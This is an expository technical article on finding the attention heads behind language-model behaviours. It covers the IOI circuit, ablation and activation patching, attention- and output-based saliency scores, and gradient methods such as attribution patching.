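# Attention-head saliency and spectral clustering for locating the components behind a model behaviour

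## Attention heads, and what it means for one to cause a behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. Most use the transformer, a design made of stacked layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, small units that move information from one position in the text to another. GPT-2 small, an early model that much of this research relies on, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Larger models can have more than a thousand. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer what these networks compute, want to know which heads produce a given behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Saliency methods give each head a score that estimates its influence. Clustering methods, such as spectral clustering, group heads with similar connections or activity. With either method, researchers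 usually check the result by changing the heads it identifies, running the model again and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

### From tokens to a prediction

The model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every component reads from and adds to. Each layer applies its attention heads and then a feed-forward network (an MLP). The heads carry information between positions, while the MLP works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix $W_U$. This gives one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

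Every component writes to the stream by addition, so the logits split into a sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it out as

$$\text{logits} = x\,W_U + \sum_{\text{heads}} h\,W_U + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} m\,W_U ,$$

where $x$ is the original token vector at the final position and $h$ and $m$ are the vectors that each head and each MLP add there. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation.) Each head therefore has a direct contribution to each logit. It can also have an indirect one, because later heads and MLPs read what it wrote, and this second route causes most of the difficulty in what follows.

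### Where a head reads and what it writes

A head has four weight matrices. At position $i$ it forms a query $x_iW_Q$, and at every position $j$ up to and including $i$ it forms a key $x_jW_K$ and a value $x_jW_V$. The match between query and key sets the attention weight:

$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i W_Q W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad h_i = \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O .$$

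Here $d_h$ is the width of the head, which is often 64, much smaller than the width of the stream. The weights $a_{ij}$ sum to 1 across the positions $j$. The head uses them to average the values, and the output matrix $W_O$ maps the result back to the width of the stream.

The four matrices act only in pairs. The product $W_{QK}=W_QW_K^{\top}$ determines where the head reads, and the product $W_{OV}=W_VW_O$ determines what it writes after reading there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treated the two products as separate objects and found a small defect in one-layer models that results from this separation. If a single head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the QK matrix links "keep" to the preposition and the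 OV matrix links "keep" to the last word, but nothing in the head links the preposition to the last word.

Heads in different layers can do more in combination than alone. The best-known example is the induction head. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it attends to the token after the earlier "cat" and promotes that token, "sat", as the next one. In the simplest version, this takes two heads. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "sat" also contains information about "cat". The induction head's query at the second "cat" then matches the key at "sat", and its OV matrix copies "sat" to the output.

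That mechanism is hard to verify from the weights of a large model. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) therefore defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed the current one last time and raises its logit. They argued that such heads account for much of a model's ability to use earlier context. Their evidence, from 34 models and more than 50,000 head ablations, was causal for small models, but they rated it as correlational for large ones.

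### Turning a behaviour into a number

To measure a head's influence on a behaviour, researchers need a behaviour metric, a single number that stands for it. The standard test case comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Give the model the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. The task is called indirect object identification, or IOI, and the metric is the logit difference:

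$$LD = \text{logit(Mary)} - \text{logit(John)} .$$

A logit difference is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so a value of 3.0 means the model gives "Mary" about 20 times the probability of "John". Over 100,000 sentences of this kind, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. But the probability of the right name averaged only 49%, because many words other than names can follow "to".

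The logit difference is a better metric than that probability because, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a head that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started. The logit difference is also unaffected by heads that promote names in general, because they raise both logits equally. However, when the wrong name was ahead, damage that only flattens the model's predictions can look like an improvement, so it is worth checking the two logits separately.

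### The circuit behind the task

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a task. Wang and colleagues traced one for IOI by working backwards from the logits, asking at each step which earlier heads fed the heads they had already found. They identified 26 heads in seven roles. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

| Role | Heads | What they do on the example sentence |
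|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repeat by way of the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, turn the name movers away from "John", the subject (S) |
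| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly take over the copying if the name movers are gone |

Some of these labels are better supported than others. When Wang and colleagues passed the vector of a name through a name mover's OV matrix, that name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called heads 5.8, 5.9 and 0.10 "fuzzy" members of their classes because their attention spreads over several tokens. The induction heads also have an unusual role in this task, because the S-inhibition heads use their output mainly as a pointer to the position of the first "John". A head's usual function is therefore an imperfect guide to its function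 in a particular task.

The researchers kept only the circuit's heads active, each at the token positions where it acts in the circuit, and replaced the output of all other heads with averages. They left the MLPs alone. The logit difference stayed at 87% of its original value. In a harder test, they compared how the circuit and the full model responded when the same heads were removed from both. The two responded alike for randomly chosen sets of heads, but a search for bad cases found sets where they differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the whole effect. Later work often checks its results against these 26 heads, which are a good reference by the field's standards but an incomplete one.

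### Removing a head or replacing its output

Ablation means removing a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on a different input.

The choice matters because a head's output has a constant part and a part that varies with the prompt, a split that *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes explicit. Zero ablation deletes both. If later layers depend on the constant part, the model breaks even if the head contributes nothing specific to the behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero isn't necessarily a neutral value for the network, and Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy in practice. Mean ablation deletes only what varies across the reference set, so its effect depends on what that set contains. Every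 IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would preserve the information that a name is repeated. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with three different names.

The choice between zero and mean ablation sometimes makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five selected heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 40.6 points when their outputs were replaced with zeros and by 36.3 when they were replaced with means. Removing five random heads lowered the score by about 6 points. In the experiments for *Thinking Sparks!*, however, mean ablation often failed to separate one group of heads from another.

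A coding mistake can also make an ablation remove the wrong thing. Most code concatenates the outputs of all the heads in a layer and multiplies them by one output matrix. After that step, every slice of the vector mixes output from all the heads in the layer, so zeroing a slice does not isolate one head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared this mistake with the correct procedure on a copying task in a model with 144 heads. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.057, and their top five heads had none in common.

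Activation patching is more targeted. It replaces a component's activation with its value from a second, matched input and measures the change in the metric. For the example sentence, the matched input could be "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". The researcher runs this corrupted prompt and saves the head's output. They then run the original, clean prompt twice, once unchanged and once with the saved output replacing the head's own.

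Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 on the clean run and 1.8 with the head replaced. The head's effect is

$$3.0 - 1.8 = 1.2 .$$

The odds in favour of "Mary" have dropped from about 20 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Researchers often divide such an effect by the gap in logit difference between the clean and corrupted runs. If the corrupted run has a logit difference of −3.0, the gap is 6.0 and the head accounts for 0.2 of it. A negative name mover would get a negative score, since replacing it raises the logit difference.

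The 1.2 includes downstream effects, since later heads read a changed stream and their outputs changed too. To isolate the direct effect, Wang and colleagues used path patching, which lets the replaced output reach only a chosen target and holds the other heads at their original values.

The figure is also specific to this pair of prompts. Both contain two names and a gift, so a head that signals that a name comes next would have much the same output on both, and patching it would change almost nothing. The corrupted prompt should also be an ordinary sentence. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) added random noise to the second name instead of swapping it. Head 0.10 then appeared to hurt performance, although the original circuit analysis had found that it helps. Its attention pattern had largely broken down under the noise.

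### Carrying information, being necessary, being sufficient

Three different claims hide behind the phrase "this head is responsible".

The weakest claim is that the head carries information. A researcher can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read "John" off the head's output. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the rest of the model may not use it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes probing as a way to rank candidates before an intervention. Attention weights have the same weakness. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes experiments in which removing heavily attended tokens often changed little, while removing lightly attended ones sometimes ruined the prediction.

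A head is necessary if disrupting it alone in a clean run impairs the behaviour. The worked example above tests this, using the direction of patching that Heimersheim and Nanda call "noising". A head is sufficient if restoring its clean output alone in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back ("denoising"). *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score chatbot answers, labels its patching modes the same way. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these tools for non-experts, teaches denoising, so it treats a shift in the answer as evidence of sufficiency.

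Necessity and sufficiency don't imply each other. If heads A and B feed a component C that works only when both inputs are good, corrupting A breaks the behaviour, so A is necessary. But restoring only A in a run where both are corrupted doesn't recover the behaviour, so A is not sufficient. If C instead works when *either* input is good, restoring A is sufficient, but corrupting only A doesn't break the behaviour because C still gets a good input from B, so A is not necessary. Backup heads create this second situation in real models, so a researcher who only removes heads one at a time will underestimate the importance of the heads they back up.

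A sufficiency test can also miss earlier components that a sufficient one depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean value already includes the information the early head copied. Denoising would therefore never reveal the early head. In practice, sufficiency often shows little more than that a component comes late enough in the model to carry the answer.

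Even in the known IOI circuit, single-head tests find only some of the heads. Zhang and Nanda restored GPT-2 small's heads one at a time over 500 IOI prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the average. Using the logit difference as the metric, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers.

### What the measurements cost

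Patching every head takes one forward pass per head per prompt, on top of the baseline runs. For 500 prompts, that is 72,000 passes in GPT-2 small and 512,000 in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, where each pass also takes far more compute. Researchers have to repeat the patching for each new behaviour or metric. To shorten the list of candidates before they intervene, they use saliency scores that take less compute, including gradient estimates that approximate the patching effects of all heads at once.

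Testing combinations of heads is much harder than testing single heads. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and about 481 million sets of five. Even the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. But when two heads back each other up, or work only in combination, the effect that matters is their joint effect. A method that used how heads connect or behave together to propose a few plausible groups in advance would reduce an infeasible search to a handful of experiments.

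## Scoring heads from what they attend to and what they write

The saliency scores that require the least compute need only a single forward pass, which produces each head's attention weights and the vector that head writes to the residual stream. Researchers can turn either into a score without patching.

### Scores from attention weights

The simplest score is the raw attention weight from the position where the model makes its prediction to some target position, averaged over many prompts. In the IOI example, this could be the weight from the last token to "Mary". But raw weights are hard to compare across prompts of different lengths. A weight of 0.1 is what uniform attention would give each token in a ten-token sentence, but 100 times the uniform weight in a thousand-token document.

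Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, therefore uses selectivity, which divides the attention on the target by a uniform baseline:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to the target positions}}{1/(T-k)} ,$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the context and $k$ is the number of target positions. If a head puts 0.5 of its attention on one target among 256 tokens, the baseline is 1/255 and the selectivity is 0.5 × 255, or about 127 times the baseline.

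Xu measured this on 2,000 sequences of random tokens in which a pair A B occurs once and A comes back at the end. Xu scored each head on six patterns: attending to the first token, the current token, the previous token, the few tokens before that, an earlier copy of the current token, and the token after that copy (the induction pattern). A head belongs to the class in which it scores highest, if that score is at least 30. Xu used a higher threshold of 50 for membership of an induction circuit. By the formula, these thresholds correspond to about 12% and 20% of the head's attention.

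Not all the published numbers follow from the formula. With 256 tokens and one target, selectivity cannot exceed 255, but Xu reports 27,776 for one previous-token head. An example elsewhere in the paper divides instead by the head's average attention to non-target positions. By that definition, a head with 99% of its attention on the target would score about 25,000. The two definitions give fairly similar values near the thresholds, so the choice between them should change few heads' classes. But a huge selectivity mostly reflects a tiny denominator, so it isn't evidence of a huge effect.

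Raw weights and selectivity both depend on a target that the researcher chose in advance, so a head that attends to some other useful position gets a low score. Attention entropy needs no target. For position $i$ it is

$$H_i = -\sum_{j} a_{ij} \log a_{ij} ,$$

which is zero when all the attention falls on one token and largest when the head spreads it evenly. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of positions gives a normalised entropy between 0 and 1. A low value shows that the head singles something out, but not what. In many models, it is usually the first token.

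### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to that head. Many heads then put most of their weight on a token with little meaning, called an attention sink. The sink is usually the first token, which is often a marker for the beginning of the text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) credits the name to Xiao and colleagues, although earlier researchers had called the same pattern "null attention" or a "no-op". The paper reports that about 80% of heads in Llama 3.1 405B form strong sinks.

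An attention sink lets a head do almost nothing, because the head's output is small when the token with most of the weight has a small value vector. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to an apostrophe when the previous token is one, and otherwise attends to the first token. The first token had the smallest value vector and the apostrophe had the largest. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the first token's keys are also small, but they point in nearly the same direction as the queries, so the attention scores are still high.

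Sinks make it harder to sort heads by what they attend to. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, classed 57.8% of the heads in Pythia 1B and 80.9% of those in OLMo 1B as first-token heads. If each head can have only one label, this class dominates and hides heads that do two jobs. One head in Pythia 410M had a selectivity of 287 for the first token and 124 for the induction pattern. It was labelled "first-token", but removing it alone halved the model's performance on the induction task. Xu's solution is to screen every head for the one pattern of interest, whatever else the head attends to. In a census of the 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) instead excludes attention to sinks (the first 64 positions, newlines and any token that takes more than 5% of the total) and counts it separately as each head's rate of abstention.

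A head can therefore have a high attention weight but a negligible effect. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, scored heads by their average attention to the first token, removed them one at a time and tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. In all three models they tested, removing a high-scoring head barely changed the accuracy. Removing such heads together did more harm. Pruning Llama-3.1-8B by this score at a ratio of 25% lowered its average accuracy over eight benchmarks from 0.673 to 0.631 and raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 7.7 to 20.6.

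### Equally sharp heads with unequal effects

Researchers have disagreed about whether attention weights faithfully reflect what drives a prediction since 2019, when Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation* and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied with *Attention is not not Explanation*. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) also cites Bastings and Filippova (2020), who argued that gradient-based saliency is more reliable.

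Ablation can test this head by head. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, did this for TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts values in tables. They studied the heads that move information between the table's columns, three in each of 18 layers. One task was to predict $y = ab + c$ from columns holding $a$, $b$ and $c$. In the first layer, heads 0 and 2 were equally sharp, each with a normalised entropy of about 0.22. Ablating head 2 had an effect of 0.076 standard deviations, about five times that of any other head in any layer, while ablating head 0 had almost no effect.

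The result was the same on a second task with 50 columns. In the first layer, the two heads had entropies of 0.22 and 0.24, and again only head 2 mattered. Two synthetic tasks on an unusual transformer like TabPFN can't establish how often this happens, but they do show that sharp attention doesn't prove influence. None of the scores so far uses the OV matrix, which determines what a head writes.

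### Direct logit attribution

A head's own term in the sum that makes up the logits is an obvious score. Direct logit attribution (DLA) multiplies the head's output $h$ by the unembedding matrix, using the scale that the final layer normalisation had in the original run:

$$\text{DLA}(h) = \text{LN}_{\text{cached}}(h)\, W_U .$$

This gives one number per token in the vocabulary. For the IOI metric, the researcher subtracts the number for "John" from the number for "Mary". If the head adds 2.0 to the logit of "Mary" and 0.5 to the logit of "John", it contributes 1.5 to the logit difference. One forward pass gives this figure for every head.

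Keeping the scale fixed is an approximation. If the head's vector were missing, the residual stream would have a different length and the normalisation would rescale everything else in it. The exact direct effect takes this into account:

$$\text{DE}(h) = \text{LN}(r)\,W_U - \text{LN}(r-h)\,W_U ,$$

where $r$ is the residual stream after the last layer. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared the two quantities for every head in GPT-2 small over 1,000 passages, using the logit of the correct next token. The average error was 49% of the average direct effect. In a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to work without layer normalisation, the error was zero. So in an ordinary model, small differences between heads in a DLA ranking don't mean much.

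### Combining where a head reads with what it writes

DLA adds up everything a head has read, but in a long document it matters which passage the answer came from. LOCOS (Logit-Contribution Scoring), the method of Gema and colleagues, splits a head's contribution by source position. The contribution from position $j$ to the logit of the correct token $y$ is

$$\phi_j = a_{ij}\,(x_j W_V W_O)\cdot u_y ,$$

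where $u_y$ is the unembedding vector of $y$. The score compares the passage that holds the answer (the "needle") with the rest of the document:

$$S = \sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j .$$

Here $n$ is the length of the needle and $N$ is the length of the whole context, so the fraction scales both sums to the same length. The final score is the average of $S$ over the steps where the model produces a correct answer token.

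Gema and colleagues illustrate the difference with a passage that mentions the Eiffel Tower and a question whose answer is "Yuki". Head A puts 0.30 of its attention on "Eiffel Tower", so an attention score would pick it over head B, which puts only 0.08 there. Head A's output is unrelated to the answer, so its $\phi$ is about 0, whereas head B writes towards "Yuki" and has $\phi = 1.3$.

They tested the ranking on NoLiMa, a benchmark in which the model has to understand the relevant passage because the answer isn't there to copy. They disabled the top heads by replacing each one's query vector with its average, and then measured ROUGE-L, the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

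| 50 heads disabled, chosen by | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None disabled | 0.401 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |
| The LOCOS formula with attention weights in place of $\phi$ | 0.148 |
| Best earlier attention score | 0.292 |
| Random choice | close to 0.4 |

The most informative comparison is between LOCOS and the attention-only version of the same formula, because they differ only in whether the score includes what the head writes. Including it helps less consistently than the table suggests. The two versions did about equally well on two of the six models tested. On Gemma-3-27B the attention-only version did better, since disabling the 20 heads it ranked highest cut ROUGE-L to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the top 20 from LOCOS.

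This test may also be circular, because LOCOS selects heads that raise the answer's logit, and disabling them might lower that logit even if they have nothing to do with retrieval. To check this, Gema and colleagues disabled heads that contributed strongly to the answer's logit but mostly from text outside the needle, and performance stayed near its original level. Disabling the LOCOS heads also left arithmetic and the recall of memorised facts largely intact, so these heads don't seem to be important for everything. LOCOS only works when the researcher knows where the answer is, and it gives a low score to heads that gather evidence from all over the document, however useful they are.

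### Scoring heads against a concept

DLA and LOCOS both start from a particular answer token, which is no help with a broader concept such as speaking French. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, represent the concept as a vector $v_c$ and rank heads by the cosine similarity between that vector and their output $h(p)$, averaged over a set $D$ of prompts that involve the concept:

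$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p \in D} \frac{h(p)\cdot v_c}{\lVert h(p)\rVert\,\lVert v_c\rVert} .$$

The method is called SAMD (Scalable Attention Module Discovery). The concept vector $v_c$ can be the average residual stream on prompts with the concept minus the average on prompts without it, or a direction from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into more interpretable features.

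Five of the 208 heads in Gemma-2-2B-IT stood out for French, all in later layers. When Su and colleagues multiplied these heads' outputs by −1, the share of 3,188 French questions that the model answered in French fell from 85.35% to 1.66%. The five heads they found for "San Francisco" were less specific. When they reversed the outputs of those heads, the model listed New York City and London among the cities of California.

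Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so a head that writes a tiny vector in exactly the right direction ranks above one that writes a large vector in a slightly different direction, even though the second may change the residual stream far more.

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, start from a list of words instead of a single vector. They collect a head's outputs on many prompts in a matrix $H$, with one row per prompt, and take the unembedding vectors of the words (country names, say) as a dictionary $D$. A greedy algorithm called matching pursuit then builds an approximation $H \approx WD$:

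1. Find the word whose vector correlates most strongly with the unexplained part of $H$ across all prompts.
2. Refit $H$ by least squares, using all the words chosen so far.
3. Subtract the fit from $H$ and repeat, typically for 50 rounds.

The head's score is the fraction of the variance in $H$ that the final fit explains. The same algorithm gives a readable description of a head when the dictionary is the whole vocabulary. The first five words were all names of months for one head in Mistral-7B and all numbers for another.

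Basile and colleagues tested the country-name ranking on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Reversing the sign of the top eight heads, 0.8% of the total, clearly reduced performance on questions whose answer was a country, and less so on the others. Random heads from the same layers had little effect. A simpler ranking, by the average logit a head gives to country names, found heads that mattered about equally for both kinds of question. The method also worked with an incomplete word list. Reversing 32 heads it linked to toxic words cut the number of toxic responses on one benchmark to 49% of the original, compared with 68% for the simpler ranking and 95% for random heads.

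Reversing a head is a stronger edit than ablating it because it subtracts the head's vector instead of leaving it out, which pushes the model away from the concept. The results are good evidence that these few heads can control the concept, but they may overstate how much the model normally depends on them. Head Pursuit is also limited to outputs that resemble words. The induction heads in the IOI circuit mainly signal a position in the sentence, which no list of words would describe.

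### A score without labels

Xu proposes an output score that needs no target token, concept or word list. The researcher runs $N$ prompts and puts the head's output at the prediction position into a matrix $M$ with $N$ rows. The singular values $\sigma_i$ of $M$ measure how much of the output lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Xu normalises their squares and takes the exponential of the entropy:

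$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}, \qquad \text{PR} = \exp\!\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big) .$$

The result is roughly the number of directions the head uses. A head that writes the same vector on every prompt scores 1, and one that spreads its output evenly over 20 directions scores 20. Xu calls this the participation ratio, but that name usually refers to $1/\sum_i p_i^2$. The exponential of the entropy is an effective rank. The two measures are equal when all the directions in use have equal weight and differ otherwise. For $p = (0.9, 0.1)$, the effective rank is 1.38 and the usual participation ratio is 1.22.

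Xu trained a small model to recall a code word from earlier in the text. As the model learned the task, the scores of four first-layer heads rose from about 2 to more than 20, and no other head's score changed nearly as much. The scores probably rose because each head at first attended to the same default position on every prompt and later attended to the code word, so its output began to vary with the word. Xu then repeated the analysis with other random seeds and larger models.

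Varied output isn't necessarily useful, however. First-layer heads in the Pythia models start with a score of about 60 before any training, because random attention mixes many different tokens. Xu demotes such heads by adding up each head's score over the checkpoints saved during training. Even so, in models with about a billion parameters, general-purpose heads from the first two layers dominate the top of the ranking, ahead of the induction heads. The formula also doesn't account for the size of the output. It doesn't subtract the average output first either, so a large constant part can hide a smaller part that varies with the prompt.

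### What later layers do with the output

None of these scores accounts for later components, which can erase, redirect or transform a head's output.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a case of erasure in a four-layer model. A first-layer head wrote a vector to the residual stream, and six third-layer heads later removed about 90% of it by writing in the opposite direction. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", DLA still gave the first head a large contribution towards "bottom" over "top". This contribution stayed the same when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, so it could not have come from the sentence. The erasing heads' DLA scores largely cancelled it, so the sum over all heads was sound even though the individual scores were misleading. The example covers only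 one head in one small model, and Janiak and colleagues recommend checking DLA against activation patching.

The opposite error is to overlook heads that act through other heads. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit work by changing what the name movers write, so DLA credits their effect to the name movers. DLA can similarly miss a head whose output points towards the answer only after an MLP has transformed it.

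The tuned lens is a partial correction. It uses a linear map, trained for each layer, to predict the model's final output from the residual stream at that point, but a linear map cannot reproduce what an MLP does. When Gema and colleagues added the tuned lens to LOCOS on Gemma-3-27B, two heads in layer 11 received high scores, though the original version had ranked them too low to notice.

Gema and colleagues also compared LOCOS with activation patching, which includes all of a head's effects through later layers. The two methods' top-ten lists shared only two heads on Qwen3-8B and three on Gemma-3-12B. This low overlap makes a high LOCOS score weak evidence about any single head. It doesn't show that patching has the better list, because patching one head at a time underestimates heads that have backups, and the LOCOS heads clearly mattered as a group. Patching took roughly a hundred times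 as much compute as a LOCOS pass, so they ran the comparison on only two of their six models.

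## Scoring heads with gradients

The gradient of the behaviour metric with respect to a head's output measures how the metric would respond to a small change in that output, including effects through every later layer. Gradient scores can therefore count the indirect effects that direct logit attribution misses. A single backward pass gives the gradient for all heads, so there is no need to patch each head in turn. However, a gradient only describes the effect of small changes, and removing or replacing a head is a large change.

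### A gate on each head

Suppose a gate $\xi$ multiplies a head's output $h$. At $\xi = 1$ the model runs as usual, and setting $\xi = 0$ zero-ablates the head. If the metric $M$ changed in a straight line between the two, the slope at $\xi = 1$ would equal the whole effect of the ablation:

$$M(1) - M(0) \;\approx\; \frac{\partial M}{\partial \xi}\Big|_{\xi=1} = h\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial h} .$$

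The second form follows from the chain rule. If a head writes the vector (2, 1) and the gradient of the metric with respect to that vector is (0.5, −0.3), the gate gradient is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7, so zeroing the head should lower the metric by about 0.7.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, used this quantity to choose heads to delete. Their importance score takes the loss $\mathcal{L}$ as the metric and averages the absolute value over inputs:

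$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\,h(x)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial h(x)}\right| .$$

Without the absolute value, inputs where the head helps would cancel out those where it hurts. Computing the score takes one forward and one backward pass per input, however many heads the model has.

They tested it on an English–French translation model and on BERT, an early language model, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Removing any single head usually had little effect. Of the 96 self-attention heads in the translation model's encoder, only 8 significantly changed the translation quality when removed alone, and half of those removals improved it. By deleting heads across the whole model in order of $I_h$, lowest first, they could remove 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's with no noticeable drop in performance. Surprisingly, this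 worked better than ordering heads by the measured effect of removing each one alone. This may be because accuracy and translation quality are too coarse to distinguish many of the heads, whereas the loss responds to small changes.

Like zero ablation, $I_h$ counts the constant part of a head's output. It depends on the attention pattern only through that output, so, as *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) points out, a sharply focused head and a diffuse one get similar scores if they write similar vectors. The scores hold only for the intact model, so *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) recalculates its gradient-based scores after each deletion.

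### Attention weight times gradient

A gate can also go on each attention weight instead of on the whole head. The score for the weight $a_{ij}$ is then $a_{ij}\,\partial M/\partial a_{ij}$, which estimates what the model would lose if position $i$ stopped reading from position $j$. Since a head's output is a weighted sum of what it reads, the scores add up to the gate gradient:

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_{ij}} = \sum_j a_{ij}\,(x_jW_VW_O)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial h_i} = h_i\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial h_i} .$$

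Each term has the same form as the contributions in LOCOS, with the gradient in place of the answer's unembedding vector. A token's score therefore includes its effect through later heads and MLPs, as well as its direct effect on the logits. Computing the scores still takes one forward and one backward pass.

Researchers used gradients of this kind before transformers became dominant. *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models* (2018) examined a recurrent network that judged whether two sentences contradict each other. In one example, the attention map revealed little, but the gradient with respect to the attention scores highlighted the link between "is playing" and "taking a nap", the phrases that make the sentences incompatible.

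Some versions keep only the positive products. *GLIMPSE* (2025), a method for explaining the answers of models that process images and text, weights the heads in a layer by the ratio

$$r_h = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\max(0,\; g_{ij}a_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(0,\; g_{ij})}, \qquad g_{ij} = \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_{ij}} .$$

This ratio is the head's average attention at the positions where more attention would help. Multiplying all of a head's gradients by 0.001 would leave it unchanged, so it doesn't measure how much the head matters. It also misses heads that work against the answer, such as the negative name movers in the IOI circuit.

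Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, computed attention gradients for 50 phenomena in which a translator has to use context to resolve an ambiguity. They checked the gradients on three models and two language directions by directly raising the attention between the relevant tokens, and the effects agreed with the gradient scores. A head's average attention to those tokens didn't necessarily relate to performance.

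### Attribution patching

To estimate activation patching instead of zero ablation, let the gate slide the head's output from its clean value $h$ towards its value $h'$ on the corrupted prompt. With $\delta = h' - h$, the effect of the patch and its straight-line estimate are

$$\Delta = M(h+\delta) - M(h), \qquad \hat\Delta = \delta\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial h} .$$

Both are negative when the patch lowers the metric. Setting $h' = 0$ gives the gate gradient with its sign reversed. Setting $h'$ to the head's average output estimates the effect of mean ablation.

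This is attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed as a fast substitute for activation patching. It scores every head using two forward passes (one for each prompt) and one backward pass. For 500 prompt pairs, it needs 1,000 forward and 500 backward passes in any model, while exact patching needs 72,000 forward passes even in GPT-2 small. The saving is larger for finer components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch on a 1,024-token prompt.

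They recommend attribution patching as a filter. The researcher ranks all components by the size of the estimate, then actually patches the top ones. This step catches components whose scores are too high, but it misses important components whose scores were too low for them to be patched. On Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, this procedure found the most influential components with less compute than the alternatives they tried, such as patching random subsets or fixed blocks.

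The same formula works for weights. *Weight Patching* (2026) compares a base model with its fine-tuned version and multiplies the change in each head's weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. The result estimates how much of the new behaviour would appear if the base model received only that head's new weights.

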